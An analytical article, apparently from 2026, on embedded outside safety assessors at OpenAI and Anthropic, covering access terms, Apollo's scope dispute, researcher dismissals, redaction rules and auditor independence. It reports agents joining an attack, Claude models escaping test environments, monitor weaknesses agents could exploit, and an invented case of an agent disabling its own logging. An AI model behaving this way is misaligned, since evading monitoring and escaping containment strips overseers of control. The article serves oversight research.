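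Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the standard of access that METR asked for in October for experiments on unreleased models. Under that standard, outsiders should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. With those tools, an assessor can rebuild the situation in which a model misbehaved and change one detail at a time.

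An assessor also learns more about a training run when she can search all of it than when the developer selects records for her. If she finds no deception in the selected records, that result applies only to those records, even if the developer chose them in good faith.

### From six days on site to the September pledges

Assessors in the Hugging Face investigation got sensitive records but little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. They at first had two days on site, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

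METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The three investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The team still established that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A count like this is less affected by hurried work than a judgement about what the agents were trying to do, which requires close reading of the messages.

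At about the same time, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI for a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system. The company therefore had some experience of longer visits when its chief executive made a larger promise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. Neither pledge created a legal right. "Employee-like" could also describe very different permissions depending on which employee the company had in mind, since an employee on one safety team cannot necessarily read another team's files.

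*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix any problems they find before publication. A week later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A firm that visits for a fortnight could satisfy that wording, so the accord does not oblige Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Nvidia to embed assessors, and it sets a lower standard than Altman had set for OpenAI.

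Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that, according to Anthropic, evaluators can observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic said that nobody had yet settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, and that it was discussing pilots with nonprofits. By October, METR's team of six had moved into Anthropic, and METR was investigating cases in which Claude models had escaped from test environments and reached other organisations' systems.

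Anthropic's stated terms come closer to employee-level access than OpenAI's. But a host's description of access shows what it intends to provide, and an assessor learns what she can open only when she asks for a record the host would prefer to withhold. Anthropic could also withdraw the arrangement, since no law requires it. Amodei has since published a second essay with a five-part proposal for AI legislation, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*.

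### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as pilots. Apollo and Transluce have each described their own terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms for METR and Goodfire come mainly from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi and ITPro quote at length. A dash marks a detail that press accounts leave out.

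| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training? | What is happening inside models during training, and how can researchers correct it? |
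| Team | Six people | — | Staff approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings |
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the one run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internal models |
| Records | Relevant code and training data, test results, reasoning and scores from reinforcement learning, and behaviour that monitors flagged | Transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected tests, many past transcripts, and OpenAI's written safety arguments | Internal systems, not itemised |
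| Premises | Inside OpenAI | On site, under OpenAI's common protocol | On site, with OpenAI's devices and a temporary workspace | Inside OpenAI |
| Who can refuse access | OpenAI, on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because a record is unfavourable | OpenAI must agree to the access; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI decides on each request; Transluce will publish what it refused | — |

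METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run, but METR chooses what to look for and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This suits a search for unexpected failures, because OpenAI does not have to name them in advance. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, however, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two organisations had not yet agreed the scope of a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

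METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example. ITPro reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute that count, but an assessor who can examine only one training run cannot test it. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments in this phase checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

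Transluce assesses OpenAI's tests and uses the models mainly to find out how good those tests are. Its staff can run some of their own evaluations on the same models, which could reveal behaviour that OpenAI's tests miss. Goodfire is the least like an inspector, and Mother Jones found the terms of Goodfire's "deep access" the vaguest of the four.

### How OpenAI sets scope and handles disagreements

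OpenAI wrote its protocols with input from the assessors. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, followed by the access, computing resources and safety arrangements that the work needs. OpenAI then provides a secure place on its premises to do the work. The agreed scope limits all the later steps. According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. A log from an unlisted model can therefore fall outside the agreement, in which case OpenAI would not need to cite security or confidentiality to withhold it.

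An assessor can request more access during an assessment. OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's requests, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This makes a refusal more visible than a patrol officer's decision not to call the unit. But an assessor can request only what she knows or suspects exists, so she will not mention in her report a list of near misses that nobody told her about.

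Transluce has also set out how it can escalate a disagreement with OpenAI. It first takes a complaint to its point of contact at OpenAI. It can then take the complaint to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the ordinary steps are not enough.

The committee is independent of the managers whose decisions it would review, but it is still part of the host organisation. Transluce describes no further appeal to a regulator, court or outside arbitrator. Delay is also a problem, because a two-week disagreement about one set of records would use up a third of a six-week pilot, and an assessor may accept a poor answer to save time.

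Publicity is the assessors' strongest remaining way to put pressure on OpenAI. The company has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. This right lets outsiders judge how much weight to give a finding, and it gives OpenAI a reason to settle reasonable requests privately. It is less effective if OpenAI decides that a public complaint about access would do less damage than the requested records would.

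### The argument over employee-level access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk about their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she compared their position to that of an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. The comparison is fair, because much of what an employee knows about a model comes from casual remarks, such as an engineer's complaint that a monitor was down over the weekend, which would not appear in a set of selected records.

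Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agreed that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access in the week he left, and asking colleagues why such conversations were happening at all after what Altman had promised. Dismissed employees have a reason to think badly of the company, but Transluce has no such grievance and reached the same conclusion about its own terms, stating that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised.

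OpenAI has not argued that it gives embedded assessors the same terms as employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI's other reasons for the difference are security, confidentiality and the lack of an agreed standard.

The security reason is partly convincing. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. This fear is plausible in METR's case because it works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping the work on company devices makes copying harder, but an assessor may still remember a training method she has read about. Employees could also take what they know to a competitor, though they do not normally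 work for both companies at once.

Confidentiality explains the lack of Slack access better than it explains the limits on records. A company's messages mix safety discussions with personal matters, legal advice and unrelated business, and would take work to sort. A log of one model's behaviour in training contains much less of that material. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable, which is useful, but Apollo can't easily enforce the promise. If OpenAI withholds a file and cites security, Apollo can't independently check whether the file was also unfavourable.

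OpenAI's weakest reason is the lack of a standard. The company told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers have not all agreed on a standard, as Anthropic also says. But METR had published its proposal a month before, and Transluce will document its conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Without an agreed standard, OpenAI was free to choose generous terms or narrow ones, and Altman's pledge had given it a benchmark.

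The assessors accepted these terms knowingly. Transluce wrote that it would see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and that it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Both had reason to think that refusing would leave them with less evidence and no better terms, and that a successful pilot would make OpenAI more comfortable with the next one. The risk is that OpenAI can announce independent assessors immediately while broader access is still only planned, and that the assessors have less to bargain with once their names are on the company's website.

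### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported the complaint on 4 December and noted that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had accepted those terms as a compromise and now thought OpenAI was offering less than the two had agreed.

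OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, rejected this. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest account of the exchange, quotes him calling it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but her comment did not address what Apollo could see.

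Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports a more specific answer from a technical employee of OpenAI, named as Roon, who said that the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next. If so, Meinke's phrase may have understated the offer, because a full run of an advanced model could produce an enormous amount of evidence. Alternatively, the two men may have described the same offer, because developers use "training run" both for a model's whole training and for one stage of it, such as reinforcement learning, and "part" could refer to the stage.

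Chen's word "initial" suggests another possible misunderstanding. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so he may have been describing the first while Meinke was describing the whole. Yet for the first stage alone, the November announcement offered "selected public and unreleased models", along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. On an ordinary reading, one run of one model, even a large run, is less than that. The word "selected" still left the choice of models to OpenAI, and both sides may have thought the word harmless when they signed.

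Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, had criticised the programme from the start, so the memo is not a fresh, neutral opinion. The point about insufficient access is easier to judge on its merits, because anyone can compare the claims with the evidence on offer.

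The talks were still going on when Faisal wrote on 5 December, with no settlement announced. Faisal adds that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models and that companies can host outside assessors instead. That argument gives OpenAI a strong reason to reach an agreement that Apollo will publicly describe as adequate.

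### What one training run can support

Apollo had agreed to examine four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it aligned and under control. If Meinke's description of the scope is right, the evidence would be much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

| Claim | What one part of one model's training could show | What Apollo would still need |
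|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Whether that part of the training rewarded it | Other stages of training, and other models |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | How checkpoints from that part behave in Apollo's tests | The finished model and the models that staff now use |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Nothing directly | Records of internal use and alerts from monitors |
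| A model's reasoning would give subversion away | Whether it did so in any cases Apollo finds in those transcripts | The same check on finished models doing real work |

The access Roon describes would improve the first row considerably by letting Apollo follow one model through all of its training. The third row would hardly change, because a complete training run would not show what models did when OpenAI's engineers gave them real work and permissions. The Hugging Face attack did not come from ordinary internal work either, but it showed that agents can do serious damage before the public has access to them.

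A narrow scope weakens reassuring findings more than findings of a problem. If Apollo finds one clear case in which training rewarded subversion, it has disproved the first claim even though it saw only one run, but finding no such case would support a conclusion only about that run. A company that wants outside reassurance therefore has more to gain from broad access than one that only wants to hide problems.

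Even within a single run, finding no subversion in a sample does not rule it out in the rest. If Apollo read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random, could recognise subversion, and found none, it could be 95 percent confident that subversion occurs in fewer than about one transcript in 1,000. A run of ten million transcripts could still contain nearly 10,000 cases. Apollo could lower that limit by reading more transcripts or by searching for suspicious phrases. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, the calculation would not apply to the run. Training transcripts, however many Apollo read, would not let it estimate how often subversion occurs in internal use.

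Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. If OpenAI keeps to the scope that Meinke described, Apollo will have to list the claim about internal use as one it could not assess.

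## What assessors may learn from employees and publish

An engineer may know about an incident that is not properly recorded in any log. For the public to learn about it, the engineer must be free to talk to an assessor, the assessor must confirm the account, and the finding must remain in the report after the company reviews the draft. If part of the finding is cut, the report must disclose the omission. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a rule for each step, and at each step someone can prevent disclosure.

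| Step | Who can stop it | What Apollo can do then |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer tells Apollo | The engineer, by keeping quiet, or OpenAI, by leaving him off its approved list | Suggest him for the list |
| Apollo confirms the story | OpenAI, by declining to confirm it, if Apollo has no other proof | Report that OpenAI declined |
| OpenAI reviews the draft | OpenAI, by requesting the removal of confidential material | Explain how the removal affects its conclusions |
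| The report tells readers what is missing | Apollo, by not mentioning it | — |

### Approved lists and unexpected contact

OpenAI draws up the list of employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News. If someone who is not on the list approaches an assessor, in writing or in person, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports. OpenAI has responded to critics by saying that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not yet on the list.

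Such a list has some innocent uses. The company can tell the people on it what they may share and give them time for interviews. An assessor is also less likely to base a finding on a guess by someone from another team. But Von Arx of Nightingale wants interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots", and managers may not know in advance which employees have noticed one.

The rule on unexpected contact makes it almost impossible for employees to approach an assessor confidentially. Suppose an engineer thinks his manager has played down an incident. If he writes to Apollo, OpenAI will presumably learn his name before he has explained anything. He can complain inside the company, but he may want to talk to an outsider because he no longer trusts the internal channels.

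The other assessors' rights are less clear. Von Arx thought that only two of the four could really talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI promised each of them "researchers who can provide context" in its announcement, which thezvi quotes. The passage on METR lists checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records but no people. METR may still get interviews, because OpenAI's general description of the programme, quoted by ITPro, includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Anthropic has encouraged staff to treat METR's team much like alignment colleagues, so an employee there has less reason to wonder whether a conversation is allowed.

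### The October dismissals

Permission to speak is of little use to employees who think they could be fired for using it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

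OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note explaining the decision, written by the company's research leaders. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the employees had described in a public letter. They denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They did not identify the information, the policy or the person who received the information in the note.

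Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

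Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the claim in the letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He therefore shared some materials, and the disagreement may be about whether they were still sensitive.

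Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this. Outsiders do not know what any of the three shared, who received it, whether a written policy forbade it, or whether OpenAI had the same complaint against all three. CNBC (2026) names only Balesni and Korbak as blaming their contact with evaluators. The two sides may even be describing the same messages. Korbak could have considered an explanation part of his job while the company's investigators considered it an unauthorised disclosure. In its note, OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns, but does not say whether the sensitive information went to METR.

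The employees Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but this has not happened. In November the company signed a new agreement with METR, though its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

The dispute could discourage contact whichever account is right. If the employees are right, talking to evaluators is dangerous even for someone whose job requires it. If OpenAI is right, the three broke a clear rule, but their former colleagues cannot tell which message broke it, so the safest response is to send none. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this description. Balesni was relaying what others had told him while in a dispute with the company. Nobody has measured whether staff now talk less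 to assessors, and an engineer who keeps quiet leaves no record of it.

Fear does more damage when only a few people may speak. Suppose five engineers know about an incident, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is about 83 percent. If the dismissals cut each engineer's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance falls to 41 percent. If only two of the five are on the approved list, the same cut lowers the combined chance from 51 percent to 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an approved list and frightened staff can together keep an incident from the assessors even if nobody orders anyone to hide it.

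OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three cases. It could give everyone on the approved list a written account of what they may share, and promise not to discipline anyone who keeps to it. The promise would help more if it also covered honest mistakes, because an engineer talking about a complicated training run cannot check every sentence against a policy.

### Confirming what an employee said

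*Attestation* is the host's formal confirmation of something assessors learned in conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Thezvi quotes these terms from Apollo.

The rule protects against errors. An engineer may misremember a date or repeat a rumour, and publishing the mistake would give it undeserved authority. Employees may also speak more freely if they know that a careless remark will not be published. But the rule also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish a finding that might embarrass the company.

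In an invented example, an approved engineer tells Apollo that in October an agent working on OpenAI's own code switched off the tool that recorded its actions, leaving the next six hours unrecorded. His team restored the tool and filed the episode as a configuration error. His account bears directly on one of the claims Apollo is assessing, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

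In the first version, OpenAI investigates and confirms that a command from the agent stopped the recording for six hours. Apollo can publish this, but it cannot yet conclude that the claim is false, because the agent may have stopped the tool to free disk space rather than to escape oversight. The agent's written reasoning from just before the command might settle the question, if Apollo can get it. OpenAI may then ask Apollo to remove the exact command from the report, since an attacker could reuse it. Readers would still learn that an agent stopped its own monitoring, that OpenAI confirmed it, and that Apollo withheld the method at OpenAI's request.

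An attestation that "recording was unavailable for six hours" would be true but leave out the agent. Apollo should compare the attestation with what it asked OpenAI to confirm, and treat any important omission as a partial refusal.

In the second version, OpenAI declines, but Apollo can still look for its own proof. If monitoring records within its scope show the command followed by a six-hour gap, Apollo has established the finding independently and does not need OpenAI's confirmation. If the records are outside its scope, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can write that OpenAI declined an attestation and that this limits what Apollo can conclude about internal use. It probably cannot add that the request was about an agent switching off its own monitoring, because that would indirectly publish the engineer's information.

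Readers of the second report would know that something is missing, but not whether it is a serious incident or a misunderstanding. They should not treat the refusal as a confession, because OpenAI may have found that the engineer was wrong, or its lawyers may be reluctant to confirm anything while California is suing the company. But Apollo should not write that it found no attempts at subversion and mention the refusal only in a footnote. It has heard a credible report of a possible attempt and could not check it, so the accurate conclusion is that it could not assess the claim.

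Requesting an attestation can also expose the employee who spoke. If only three people on the approved list worked with the recording tool, OpenAI can easily guess which of them talked. After the October dismissals, that risk could keep all three quiet. Apollo can reduce the risk by searching the records first or by including the question in a longer list, but it has no safe way to ask if its only source is one engineer's memory.

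### What the host may remove

*Redaction* is the removal of material from a report before publication at the host's request. In 2025 developers described outside tests in their own documents, so redaction was often not the main obstacle. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed companies about such tests. OpenAI answered that it had worked with METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes for AI safety. It reported on their findings in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant". If a system card reported no finding from an assessor, readers could not tell whether the assessor had found nothing or OpenAI had considered the finding irrelevant.

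Assessors now also publish under their own names, but they sometimes need the host's approval, as METR needed OpenAI's for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor may also hold back without any request from the host, which is harder to detect than redaction because the omitted claim never appears in a draft. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader's comment below the report, METR also acknowledged in a footnote that it had refrained from unflattering claims to preserve working relationships, and that companies could have left the process silently at any time.

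The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI gave outsiders unusually deep access but strictly limited what they could publish. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents for misbehaviour. CNA reports that both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) adds that they could read the company's internal code and documentation, and the monitors' prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. These interviews took place before the October dismissals, so they give later teams a rough baseline for how many people will talk to them.

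The two researchers gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page internal report. They mainly estimated how much of the agents' activity the system covered and examined whether agents could disable or subvert it. They found several new weaknesses that agents could have exploited to escape monitoring or security restrictions.

As METR and Redwood had agreed, the public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some previous evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything or how important it was.

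METR published the summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. By then OpenAI had told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their work also covered the monitoring system only as it existed on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it during the exercise. The summary is good evidence that the system had weaknesses in July, but readers have only OpenAI's word for its condition in October. They would have had better evidence if the same researchers had returned for a few days to repeat the attacks that had worked.

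METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's and Transluce's agreements with OpenAI do allow more disclosure. A dash marks a term the published accounts leave out.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may redact | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
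| Whether the assessor may tell readers about redactions | Not independently | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Results on unreleased models | — | — | Not for publication if the model is internal-only |
| Who gets the full version | OpenAI's researchers and security staff | — | The Safety and Security Committee |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | Two reports | One report |

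OpenAI's description of METR's November assessment covers scope and access but not publication. METR may have obtained better publication terms than it had in the summer, but the description does not show whether it did.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the permitted grounds for redaction are very broad because almost everything its staff see inside OpenAI is non-public. Apollo's term, "confidential information", may be nearly as broad. The ban on removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable is easy to satisfy, since an embarrassing log usually contains some technical detail that the company can reasonably call confidential. The ban is more useful for conclusions than for evidence. UA.News reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions, while OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo offers. Readers may therefore have to trust much of what Apollo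 concludes without seeing all the evidence.

The rule on internal-only models could make Transluce's public report more reassuring than its full one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests work well on two released models but miss deception in a model that only employees use, it could publish only the first result. It could tell readers that a restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but they would have to guess in which direction. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people with authority over OpenAI's managers would at least see the bad result. The researchers and security staff who received the July report had less power than the committee to insist on a change of policy, though they may have been better able to repair the monitors.

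### Secrecy and the reader

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A detailed account of a weakness in a monitor would help attackers until the company fixed the weakness, and it might also help future models, which learn from text on the public internet. Rivals could copy a training method from a careful description of what went wrong with it. An employee who admits a mistake to an assessor may not want it made public.

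Assessors also have information to protect. A developer that sees an assessor's tests could train its next model to pass them, and assessors who run their tests on the company's own devices may find it difficult to keep them private. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that such evaluations can be effective only if developers and evaluators can each protect their own information, and examines cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so.

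These reasons support hiding the content of some evidence, but seldom the fact that it is missing. An assessor could write, for example, that OpenAI had removed two pages on how a monitor selects conversations, citing security, and that the main conclusion does not depend on them. Readers could then judge how much to trust the rest of the report, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. This disclosure matters because people act on these reports. NPR reported that a recent assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development prompted calls for new regulation. Anyone drafting a law based on such a report should know whether the company had evidence removed from it.

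Exceptions arise when mentioning a redaction could reveal an unannounced model or show attackers where to look before a weakness is fixed. In most such cases, the assessor could wait and disclose the redaction once the company had released the model or fixed the weakness. OpenAI says it had patched the production vulnerabilities by the time the July pilot's summary appeared, so security was by then a poor reason not to tell readers what the summary left out.

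Apollo Research has the right to tell readers about gaps in its work but no obligation to, and it has a reason to be tactful because it hopes for broader access later. A fixed format would leave less room for tact. Apollo would list every redaction and every declined attestation, with the general subject, the reason OpenAI gave and the effect on the conclusion, so it would not have to decide each time whether a complaint was worth damaging the relationship.

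### Declining to give a verdict

An assessor can also decide that the evidence is too weak to support any verdict. Companies often cite Apollo Research's tests in system cards, and Apollo's *Scheming research* lists these contributions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and earlier checkpoints.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. In the card, Anthropic warned readers not to count the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

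Without that explanation, a reader who saw Apollo's name in the card might have assumed that the model had passed. Apollo's refusal did not stop the release, and a company under commercial pressure may not mind losing one paragraph of a long document. A refusal carries more weight in an embedded assessment, because the company has announced the assessment in advance and wants to point to the result. The published terms do not oblige Apollo to reach a conclusion on all four of its claims. If OpenAI declines an attestation that matters or withholds the records on internal use, Apollo can leave the affected claim without a verdict, and OpenAI will have hosted six assessors for four months without getting the reassurance it wanted.

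## Who selects, pays and rotates the outside staff

Apollo may leave a claim without a verdict, but it has reasons to avoid doing so. It wants OpenAI to invite it back on better terms, it has salaries to pay, and after four months its assessors will know and perhaps like the people whose work they are judging. An assessor might soften her report without being asked because the host chose her, because the host pays her, or because long contact has led her to see things as the host does.

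Letting a company choose its assessor can make reports milder even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five firms differ in strictness and, given the same ten borderline problems, would call one, two, three, four and five of them serious. If someone drew a firm at random, the report would list three serious problems on average. A company that picks the mildest firm gets a report that lists one, even if a charity pays for the assessment.

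Payment affects what the chosen firm writes. Suppose an assessor plants 100 attacks and the company's monitor misses 30. She could write that the monitor failed or that it has room to improve. If her firm wants another contract, her manager has a reason to prefer the second version and may sincerely think it fairer.

An assessor who spends a year with the engineers learns how hard the monitor was to build, and she may come to think that catching 70 attacks is impressive. This shift in judgement is called *capture*. A captured assessor believes her own report, unlike one who has taken a bribe. Capture is hard to distinguish from expertise, because catching 70 attacks may really be impressive. A host or regulator could test for it by giving the same evidence to a newcomer and comparing their conclusions.

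### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The regulator accredited the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

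The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold it. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

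Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as they would if auditors were inventing numbers to let plants pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from each other), mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants. This modest improvement came from changing the rules for auditors, without changing the limits on pollution.

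Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The old system's false reports therefore did not come only from a few dishonest firms that stricter accreditation could have excluded.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment, because the same plants received all the changes at once. The invented figures below give the share of violations that auditors would falsely report as compliant under each of two explanations.

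| Explanation | Old rules | Central payment only | Repeat measurements only | All the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment does all the work | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Repeat measurements do all the work | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The experiment produced data only for the first and last columns, which are identical in both rows. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a separate group of plants for each measure alone: central payment, repeat measurements, random assignment and the accuracy bonus. With 473 plants, each group would have been small, and the regulator mainly wanted to know whether the whole package worked.

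The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that AI companies should avoid paying their assessors. Repeat measurement may have mattered more than who paid the auditors, and it would be easier to introduce, because a second team could rerun a random sample of an assessor's tests without changing the funding. However, a second instrument can measure the dust from a chimney, whereas two careful assessors may disagree about whether a model's written reasoning shows deception. Random assignment would also be difficult because it requires interchangeable assessors, and few organisations can do this work.

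### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

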